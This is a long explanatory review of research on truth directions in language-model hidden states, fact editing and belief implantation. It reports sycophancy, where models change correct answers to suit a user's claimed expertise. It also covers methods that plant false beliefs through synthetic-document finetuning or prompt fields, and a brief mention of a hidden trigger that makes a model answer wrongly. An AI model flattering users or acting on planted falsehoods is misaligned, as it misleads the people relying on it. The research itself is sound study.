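| Tokyo is in France | (3, 1) | 7 |

Neither number separates true from false by itself. The first is 3 for both statements about Tokyo, and the second is higher for the false statement about Paris than for the true one. The true statements have an average hidden state of (4, 3), and the false ones have an average of (2, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the truth direction, (2, 1). Projecting a statement onto this direction means multiplying its first number by 2 and its second by 1, then adding the results, which gives the scores in the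 last column. The two averages score 11 and 6, so a natural cut-off is 8.5, halfway between them. If "Canberra is in Australia" produces the hidden state (4, 2), it scores 10 and the probe classifies it as true.

Researchers can also use the direction to alter a hidden state, which they call steering. Adding (2, 1) to the state for "Tokyo is in France" gives (5, 2), which scores 12. If the model then treats the statement as true, the direction affects its output.

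In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published an early method that needed no labels. It looked for a direction that gave consistent values to a statement and its negation. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on statements labelled true or false. The same year, Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that truth directions emerge as models get larger, and that the directions in larger models apply across more subjects and sentence structures. They also identified a small group of hidden states that influenced whether a model called a statement true. But they warned that a probe might detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples, and much of the later work has investigated whether probes do this.

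Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and one that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

### Why training might produce one

Pretraining does not require a model to judge whether statements are true, so it is not obvious why a truth direction should exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it helps with prediction because false statements tend to appear in the same texts, which Joshi and colleagues' account of personas also assumes. If a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents the claim as false can better predict that the text will also call the Earth flat.

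The evidence for clustering comes from 2,913 articles in which annotators labelled 71,274 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. The share of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than it would by chance. However, the labels record whether an event took place, so an accurate report that a planned attack never happened counts as false. The data are therefore only indirect evidence that mistaken claims cluster.

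The size of the benefit is easiest to see in a simplified world, where every text names two subjects and gives an answer for each. In a share ρ of the texts both answers are right, and in the rest both are random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that tracks whether a text is true saves, on the second answer,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. Suppose 80% of the texts are true. A model that does not distinguish true texts from false ones has to give the right second answer a probability of 80% in every text. In a true text, its loss on that answer is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, compared with zero for a model that does distinguish them. In a false text, it has only 20% left to spread over the random answers, so each gets a fifth of the probability it should have, which adds log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, to the loss. Distinguishing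 the texts therefore reduces the average loss by 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. The reduction is largest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on such texts, followed by a step that rescales each hidden state to a standard length. The model compares the answer in the text with the answer it has memorised. When the text says that the capital of France is Rome, the model adds a vector for Paris, the expected answer, and subtracts one for Rome. It also adds a vector for Italy, Rome's country, and subtracts one for France. If these four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the result has a squared length of 4. If the text says Paris instead, the vectors cancel completely. In practice the cancellation may be only partial, but a true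 statement still leaves a shorter vector than a false one.

The rescaling step then enlarges whatever else is in the shorter vector, including the prediction for the second subject. A true first statement therefore makes the model more confident in what it has memorised about the second subject. The rescaling also creates the truth direction, because without rescaling no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones.

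When the researchers trained every part of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, the model memorised the answers within the first 1,000 batches. It then assigned those answers a probability near 1, even in false texts. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples, and at roughly the same time the model began to assign its memorised answers a lower probability in false texts. It makes sense that memorisation came first, because a model can't detect a mismatch until it has an answer to compare with the text. The direction took longer to appear when 99.9% of the texts were true, and it did not appear when all of them were.

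Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences about real facts went through the same two phases, although each learned only one type of fact, such as which language someone speaks. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, the right answer was about 4.6 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Steering the model along the truth direction after false sentences raised the probability of the right answer. These results fit the hypothesis but do not show that Llama uses the same mechanism, and Ravfogel and colleagues think their mechanism is probably one of several that could produce a truth direction.

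In all of this work, "true" means the answer that appears most often for a subject in the training data. If most of the small transformer's training texts named Sydney as Australia's capital, it would memorise Sydney, and Canberra would be the mismatch. Its hidden states would still separate two kinds of statement, but the statement on the "true" side would be false. Solving much of the truth representation problem could therefore leave the truth source problem entirely unsolved.

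The false texts in the experiment also contained random errors. If they had all told the same false story, representing which story a text followed would presumably still have helped the model predict it. But nothing would have shown which story was true, as in Krestnikov's experiments with equal amounts of truth and coherent error.

### Four criteria for a belief

A probe might read a state that tracks the most common answer instead of the true one. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that help rule out such substitutes: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in the model's answers. Coherence covers paraphrases as well as negations, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup".

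All four criteria are matters of degree, and no single one is enough. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. They can test coherence without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. But popular opinion can also be fairly coherent.

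A probe's accuracy can be misleading. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but the test contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. They also found that Burns and colleagues' method failed on sentences rephrased with negations. A probe may succeed on simple statements by detecting whether two names belong together, a method that would fail on "Paris is not in France", which is false even though the names belong together.

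Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this failure depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, which means that they got almost all of them backwards. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both. The model seems to first represent whether the city and country match, and to process the word "not" later. So negation no longer counts against a truth direction for simple facts, provided that researchers probe the middle layers.

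### Statements about things that do not exist

A probe trained only on true and false statements must classify every claim as true or false, including claims the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how probes handle such claims in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They collected statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, then added statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled these as neither true nor false, though some philosophers would call them false because the things they name don't exist.

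Standard probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to favour one answer regardless of the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe did better. It combines three classifiers, for true, false and neither, and examines every token in the statement instead of only the last.

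They also found that truth and falsehood lie along two largely separate directions rather than at opposite ends of one line. They measured how many dimensions the "true" and "false" directions jointly occupy, which would be 1 if the directions were exact opposites and 2 if they were at right angles with equal weight. The average was 1.93. Steering the models along the "true" direction changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word, and the effect was almost three times as large as with the simple difference between averages. A single score running from false to true therefore seems too simple to describe these hidden states.

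It is less clear what the "neither" signal tracks. The name "Staakess" does not appear in a model's training data, so a classifier could identify the statement by its unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that natural examples would be a better test. One would be a statement giving the wrong birthday for a real but obscure person, because its words are all familiar but the model still has no basis for judging whether it is true.

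### Coherence and stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used the same three subjects to test coherence in 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Its probes gave each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. They also gave probabilities to conditional statements of the form "Given x, P", where x and P are statements. The logic the paper adopted links these probabilities. For example, "Given x, P" cannot be more likely to be true than P by itself.

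At most 0.21% of the pairs obeyed all the rules exactly, but most violations were small. For cities, adjusting each probability by about 1.5 percentage points was typically enough to make the numbers coherent, compared with 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. Some of this near-coherence may come from the probes rather than the models, because the researchers trained the probe for conditional statements on labels that followed the same logic.

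They also measured how well each belief survived when combined with other statements the model did not disbelieve. If a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. On average, a belief about a city survived about 88% of the other statements, compared with 71% for medicines and 74% for word meanings. Another way of estimating the probabilities gave figures much closer to 100%, so the comparison between beliefs is more reliable than the percentages. Different models tended to have fragile beliefs about the same statements, even after the researchers allowed for how strongly each model supported them.

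*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested stability in 21 models by treating some of the "neither" statements as true. One version of the test relabelled those statements and retrained the probe. The share of true statements no longer classified as true was under 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The other version put 100 of the statements in the prompt before asking the model about a real fact. The median model stopped calling about half of the true statements true when the prompt contained invented cities, and 27% when it contained places from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom.

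These results don't establish that models hold firm beliefs internally and abandon them when they answer, because the two versions changed different things. Retraining the probe left the hidden states unchanged, so it tested only whether the boundary between true and not true could shift slightly without misclassifying many facts. The prompt changed the model's input, and with it the hidden states. To compare the two properly, researchers would have to apply the original probe to the hidden states that the model produces when given the misleading prompt.

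### From one kind of truth to another

A belief state should work across different subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and judgements about ethical behaviour. Probes trained on one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and also worked well on the other four.

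This is strong evidence of uniformity, but the fictional statements complicate the interpretation. One of them is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in Tolkien's story but doesn't describe the real world. If a probe trained on real facts also classifies this statement as true, it is detecting something besides facts about the real world. This isn't a defect in the probe, since most people would also call the sentence true. But it fits Ravfogel and colleagues' account, in which the signal marks agreement with what the training text usually says about a subject.

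The probes failed on two kinds of dishonest answer (AUROC about 0.55). In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question, whether or not it was correct, because the user claimed expertise and preferred another option. In the second, the user told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. A probe that tracked only truth should have classified the second kind backwards, while one that tracked only the user's expectations should have classified it correctly.

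Training a single probe on all the datasets restored high performance on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two. However, a shared direction is limited evidence of a shared representation, because one direction can work across kinds of statement that the model represents separately. Suppose true and false factual statements differ only in the first number of a hidden state, and true and false answers that flatter the user differ only in the second. Adding the two numbers would separate true from false in both cases.

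Post-training seems to make the separation worse. Before post-training, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on answers that changed to please the user, in both the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. After post-training, the AUROC was 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one.

Poulis and colleagues found another limit by making statements harder to check while keeping the subject the same. Probes trained on the locations of single cities also worked on negated statements, on pairs of facts joined by "and", and on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check as two separate facts. With five cities in the list, the model has to count. A probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57. The drop in performance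 began with lists of three cities.

Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Hidden states clearly separated correct sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" from incorrect ones, but the separation emerged in later layers than it did for facts about cities. A probe trained on single sums also worked on facts about cities. The separation weakened with two operations and nearly vanished with three, as in "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". A probe trained on problems with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on problems with three.

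The probe may fail because the model works out whether the statement is true but represents the result in a form the probe cannot read. Or the model may never work out the answer, so its hidden states don't contain it. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions, so the arithmetic results are consistent with both explanations. For counting, the score of 0.82 shows that the hidden states contain some information about truth, in a different direction from the one for simple facts. The models they tested had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be able to check longer sums in a single pass. Writing out the steps might also help, because it turns one hard statement into several easy ones of the kind on which the probes succeed.

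Even for simple facts, the truth direction depends on the task the prompt sets. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement, while differently worded questions gave similar directions. So a model doesn't seem to represent the truth of "Paris is in France" in the same way wherever the sentence appears.

### Recall and truth

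Most of these experiments gave models statements written by researchers. The evidence for a truth signal is weaker for hallucinations, which models produce themselves. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about a subject, not whether its output is true.

In one study, researchers had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model of similar size complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then sorted the wrong answers by cause. To do this, they blocked the model from using information about the sentence's subject, here Obama, and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error depended on something the model had learned about the subject. "Chicago" would be such an error, because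 Obama's name often appears near Chicago's in the training text. If the change was smaller, the model was guessing without much use of information about the subject, as when it gives a birthplace for someone rarely mentioned in its training text.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 wrong answers that relied on a learned association and 7,381 wrong answers that did not. The researchers trained probes to tell each type of error from correct answers, and also tried two simpler signals. The table shows the AUROC for Llama.

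| Signal | Errors from a learned association | Errors without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The popularity of the subject, which has nothing to do with whether a particular answer is true, predicts errors made without an association almost as well as the hidden states do. This supports the view that probes detect these errors by detecting how familiar the subject is. When the model draws on a real but misleading association, its hidden states look much like those behind a correct answer. The same difference limits how well a model can be trained to decline questions it would get wrong. After Llama was trained to decline the questions on which it had guessed, it declined 82% of new questions of that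 type, but only 28% of those on which an association misled it and 29.5% of those it would have answered correctly.

A score of 0.69 is better than chance, so the hidden states may contain some information about truth even in the hard cases. The researchers also read the hidden states just before the model wrote its answer, when there was no complete claim yet, only "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and a likely next word. Mácha's condition concerns propositions, and the model might mark "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" as false after reading the whole sentence. If so, asking a model to reread its answers would catch errors that its hidden states do not reveal beforehand.

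For short statements of well-known facts, hidden states come close to meeting Mácha's first condition. They separate true from false accurately, they are roughly coherent, and the same direction works across many subjects. The separation is much less accurate for statements that require several steps of counting or arithmetic, and for answers adjusted to suit a user's wishes. These results do not establish whether models rely on these signals when they write. Ying and colleagues found that steering along their general truth direction made answers slightly worse, while steering along specialised ones helped.

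It is still unclear what the value represents. Common myths would be a good test, especially those that appear in the training text more often than their corrections, because the most frequent answer is then false. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right about how the signal arises, it should mark many of those myths as true. A developer could then use the signal to make a model answer "I don't know" when asked for an obscure person's birthday, but not to detect when the model repeats a mistake that most of its sources share.

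## Whether a single fact can be found and changed

A model could mark a statement as true without storing it anywhere a developer could reach. Mácha also requires that someone be able to find each represented proposition and change it without disturbing others. Model editing, which researchers have done since about 2020, directly tests whether this is possible.

### Tracing and rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL by disrupting a subject's name and then restoring hidden states. Over 1,000 statements, the disruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. At the last token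 of the name, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

They then rewrote facts with a method called ROME, which treats part of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. The table turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes these steps:

1. It computes the Space Needle's key by averaging over short random texts that end with the name.
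2. It searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It alters the table so that this key produces the new value, with as little disturbance to other entries as possible.

Their formula also gives the effect on any other subject. If that subject's key is k, its value changes by

(new value − old value) × (u · k) / (u · k\*)

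where k\* is the edited key and u is the same key adjusted for how keys are distributed in ordinary text. If the fraction is zero, the other subject is unaffected. If it is 0.1, the other subject's value moves by a tenth of the full change. Subjects with similar keys should therefore suffer most, which is the interference that Mácha hopes to prevent by putting propositions at right angles.

The formula also shows that the method edits the value stored under a subject's key, not a proposition. The key depends only on the subject, so the model looks up the same altered value for a sentence about the Space Needle's height as for one about its location. For "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the model looks up Seattle's key instead, which is why reversing the sentence requires a second edit.

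The edits still worked well by the standards of the time. In GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose old answer was still right, that answer was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced that figure to 10.3%.

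### Finding a fact and changing it are different tasks

The edits may have worked without changing the place where the model stored the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet ROME worked almost equally well on all of them. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

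The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because editing succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, in which the layer explained much less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

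Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that anyone has found or removed the original fact. Mácha's condition combines finding a proposition with changing it, but success in changing facts in GPT-J didn't depend much on finding them first.

### Side effects and consequences

Mácha's main example of damage comes from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), in which De Cao, Aziz and Titov corrected a small question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. According to *Language Without Propositions*, the correction to "Windhoek" made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for Russia's capital. De Cao and colleagues present the example as a success, in which the edit also corrected the answer to a reworded question and left predictions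 for other facts unchanged. "Moscow" could have become slightly less likely and still been the top answer, but the example does not show one correction creating another error.

Their overall results give Mácha better support. They trained a second network to work out how the first one's weights should change. On question answering, it made the requested change 94.7% of the time and preserved 98.7% of the model's other answers, so a single correction altered about one in eighty unrelated answers. Fine-tuning the whole model preserved only 67.6%. A version of their method that kept the weights close to the old values, without checking the model's answers, preserved just 46.7%. The damage depended heavily on the method, so these results do not establish a fixed level of entanglement in the model.

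A good edit should preserve unrelated answers but change those that follow from the new fact. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested prominent editing methods on 5,000 edits and found that they failed to produce such changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead gave the best scores.

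Newer methods are better, though their outputs can still be odd. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) gives an example in which researchers changed the Soviet Union's official language to Galician in Llama 3. After editing with ROME, the model also gave Santiago de Compostela, the capital of Galicia, as the Soviet capital, as one would expect if ROME edits a subject's whole entry. With MEMIT, a successor designed for many edits at once, the model gave Kiev as the capital. With a method that changes selected neurons, it still gave Moscow.

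*MetaKE* (2026) gives an example in which the edit changes the Finnish runner Tapio Kantanen's citizenship to Bulgarian. Asked about his passport, a model edited with MEMIT repeated the word "French" dozens of times. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, the model answered that his passport was Bulgarian, which follows from the edit, but it also invented a Bulgarian mother and a research project on Bulgarian sheep. The research project is an ordinary hallucination that happens to fit the edit.

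### How deeply a model can hold an implanted belief

A model might repeat a new fact without otherwise treating it as true. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a belief, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was prompting, for which they used the best of 20 persuasive system prompts written by Claude. The second was direct editing with AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that all present the claim as true. For each claim they used 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim everywhere.

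They chose 24 false claims of four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| An event that the training data cover | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air |
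| An egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The tests of generality used tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting and document training passed these tests for most claims, but AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief.

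The researchers challenged the models by telling each one that its recent training had included something false, asking it to criticise a text that repeated the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually defended it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, for example, noted that 350 °F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F.

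Egregious falsehoods were much more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The new training changed the model's answers in one setting without overriding its earlier training in the other, so it isn't accurate to say simply that the model believed the law or that it didn't.

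Slocum and colleagues first used an ordinary truth probe to test whether implanted claims resemble real knowledge inside the model. After prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was egregious. But prompted models abandoned the claims under pressure, so the probe may have been tracking what the prompt supported rather than a settled belief.

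A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted with 20 false and 20 true claims. The researchers trained probes to separate false claims from true ones and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the false claims implanted by training on generated documents, however, they missed all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe caught a claim, that does not prove the model disbelieved it, because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe could have detected that difference instead.

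Varied documents helped a model apply a belief to new tasks more than paraphrases of the same text did, while the documents' apparent credibility had little effect. So a developer can change what a model treats as true by supplying a large body of consistent text, without locating the old belief.

### Beliefs set by a prompt

Document training requires a new run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, 2026) tried to train one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and placed before each document a field containing its claim. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

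An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and did not cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Part of this gain came from training the model to stop citing the prompt. When the original model acted on a claim, it almost always cited the prompt, which is arguably better for anyone who wants accurate answers.

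The trained model often used a claim in indirect reasoning as readily as a model trained on documents about that claim alone, but it abandoned the claim more easily when users pushed back. It also did worse on claims about events after its training data, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. These had been the easiest beliefs to implant by document training. Rewarding the model for not citing the prompt raised the belief rate but made the measure less trustworthy, since the model had been trained against it.

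The study translated the model's middle-layer hidden states into the words those states made more likely, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim in the field, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true claims. This suggests the trained model was not internally rejecting the claim. It is weaker evidence that the model believed the claim, because a model could also learn to stop evaluating whatever appears in the field.

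Sutradhar and Roger also found that training models on documents about a single false claim made them worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional or invented ones. This side effect didn't show up in three general tests of ability, where scores stayed about the same. Models trained on many claims tied to the prompt kept most of their ability to make this distinction, presumably because they learned to confine each claim to prompts that contain it.

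### Reading who has which property

Editing mostly concerns facts stored in a model's weights. Facts that a model has just read offer a simpler test, because researchers know what the text says. A model that reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" has to record both the four names and which person lives in which country. Researchers call this matching of people to countries binding.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that the model attaches a shared label to things that belong together. In a prompt where Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, the hidden state for "Alice" is then roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a binding vector, and the hidden state for "Laos" contains a matching binding vector. Swapping the binding vectors of Alice and Bob makes the model answer that Alice lives in Peru. This changes both propositions, so at least in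 this small setting, researchers can change who has which property while leaving all four concepts in place.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used this structure in the experiment that Chalmers describes, where separate probes for names, countries, jobs and foods together produce a list of propositions. To find the part of the hidden states that carries binding, they moved the binding vectors of both people to their midpoint, so that the model chose between the two countries at chance level. They then shifted the hidden states in different directions to see which shifts restored the right answer.

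Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on plain sentences about two people, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The accuracy of their lists of claims was within 10% of that of the model's answers to direct questions. When the researchers used misleading instructions or a hidden trigger to make the model answer wrongly, the lists were more accurate than its answers.

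This is good evidence against the idea that a model holds only a loose cluster of concepts, but it is limited evidence about propositions in general, because every country in the test was a place where someone lived. The probes assigned the relation based on the type of word, so they could not distinguish "Alice lives in Laos" from "Alice was born in Laos" or "Alice has never been to Laos".

Binding also becomes less regular in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then replaced the model's final hidden state with one from a second prompt, which asked about Ann and whose list put her second and said she loved pie. If the hidden state recorded a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it recorded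 the name, the answer should be "ale", and if it pointed directly to the answer, "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence of all three signals. In lists of 20 groups of three linked items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two signals mattered more. An account combining all three signals predicted the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. The study thus found a structure that researchers can describe and alter, but no single location where "Tim loves tea" is stored.

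Facts that change over time are even harder to find and change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which operations change the contents of several boxes. It used probes and found that Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in its final hidden state. The model may work out what a box contains only when a question requires it, which would save computation but leave no complete record to inspect or correct.

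### Whether independence is a fair demand

AlphaEdit comes closest to the kind of change Mácha wants. Slocum and colleagues broke each false story into single-sentence claims and edited them in with AlphaEdit, which produced the least coherent beliefs of the three methods. Document training changed the weights without trying to isolate a proposition, and the beliefs it produced spread to oven software and maintenance budgets. Some entanglement is useful, because a belief that affected nothing else would be useless for reasoning.

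Mácha could reply that AlphaEdit was applied to a model never designed for independent propositions, and that he asks for independence only where it exists in reality. That is a fair demand, but meeting it requires the right dependencies between facts, and storing facts separately does not supply them. In a database, for example, changing Kantanen's citizenship leaves his passport record unchanged until someone updates that too.

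Requiring that someone be able to find each proposition is less reasonable. Being unable to locate a belief in a person's brain is no reason to deny that the person has it. People change one another's beliefs by offering evidence, without knowing where the brain stores them, and training a model on documents works similarly.

Mácha is right to object, however, when an edit damages unrelated facts. Changing what a model says about Namibia's capital should not affect one in eighty of its other answers, and changing what it says about the baking temperature of cakes should not make it worse at recognising fictional places. A person who learns one new fact does not usually have either problem.

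The changes in between are harder to classify because most editing experiments implant falsehoods, and the consequences of a falsehood depend on which other facts one holds fixed. This applies to whether Moscow would have been the Soviet Union's capital if its official language had been Galician, or whether a year would last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues wrote detailed background stories partly to settle such questions. A true correction is easier to judge because its consequences are facts about the world. If an edit corrects a model's answer about Australia's capital to Canberra, the model's answer about how far the capital is from Melbourne should also change, and anyone can check the new answer on a map.

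Implanting a true claim may also be easier than implanting a false one. Implanted claims held up best when they conflicted least with what the model had already learned, and a true claim should usually fit with what an accurate model has learned. Experiments with falsehoods may therefore make models look harder to correct than they are. A better way to test Mácha's condition would be to correct a model's actual mistakes and count how many of its other answers became right or wrong as a result.

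Even a model that failed that test would not confirm his explanation of hallucination. Side effects can explain errors that appear after a correction, including some that post-training introduces, but not why the Namibia model was wrong before anyone edited it.

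## Whether models use what they represent when they answer

A model could represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false in its hidden states and still write the sentence. A truth signal reduces hallucination only if it affects the output. Researchers can't establish that with probes, so they change the signal and check whether the answers change.

### Shifting hidden states towards the truth

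In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found truth directions in a model's attention layers. They shifted the model's internal states along these directions while it answered TruthfulQA questions, and its answers became more truthful. Researchers have since often used the same direction to detect a property and to change it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the same direction is best for both probing and steering. The earlier example with Paris and Tokyo shows why it might not be. The true statements had the hidden states (5, 2) and (3, 4), the false ones had (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the difference between the averages was (2, 1). The direction (1, 1), which just adds the two numbers, is a better probe than (2, 1), because both true statements score 7 and both false ones score 4. But it is the wrong direction for steering, because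 moving the average false state, (2, 2), to the average true state, (4, 3), requires adding (2, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 1).

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes, given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the true and false averages, Σ describes how much hidden states vary among statements with the same truth value, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives Δ, which is (2, 1) in the example, and a λ close to zero gives (1, 1). The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, the strength of each push was adjusted so that all directions disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences equally.

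The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δ. But Δ was better for steering the models towards true answers. At the same level of disturbance, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as Δ did. The best steering direction was closer to Δ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

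The accuracy of a truth probe is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the direction the probe reads. If steering along a direction changes a model's answers, the model responds to that direction but may not normally use it. Sadeghi and Becker computed their truth directions from TruthfulQA and tested them on other TruthfulQA questions, so some of the effect may come from matching the style of that test.

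### Recognising a name

The clearest evidence that models use an internal signal when they answer concerns familiarity, not truth. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they looked for features active for only one group. One feature was active for known names of all four kinds, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active for unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

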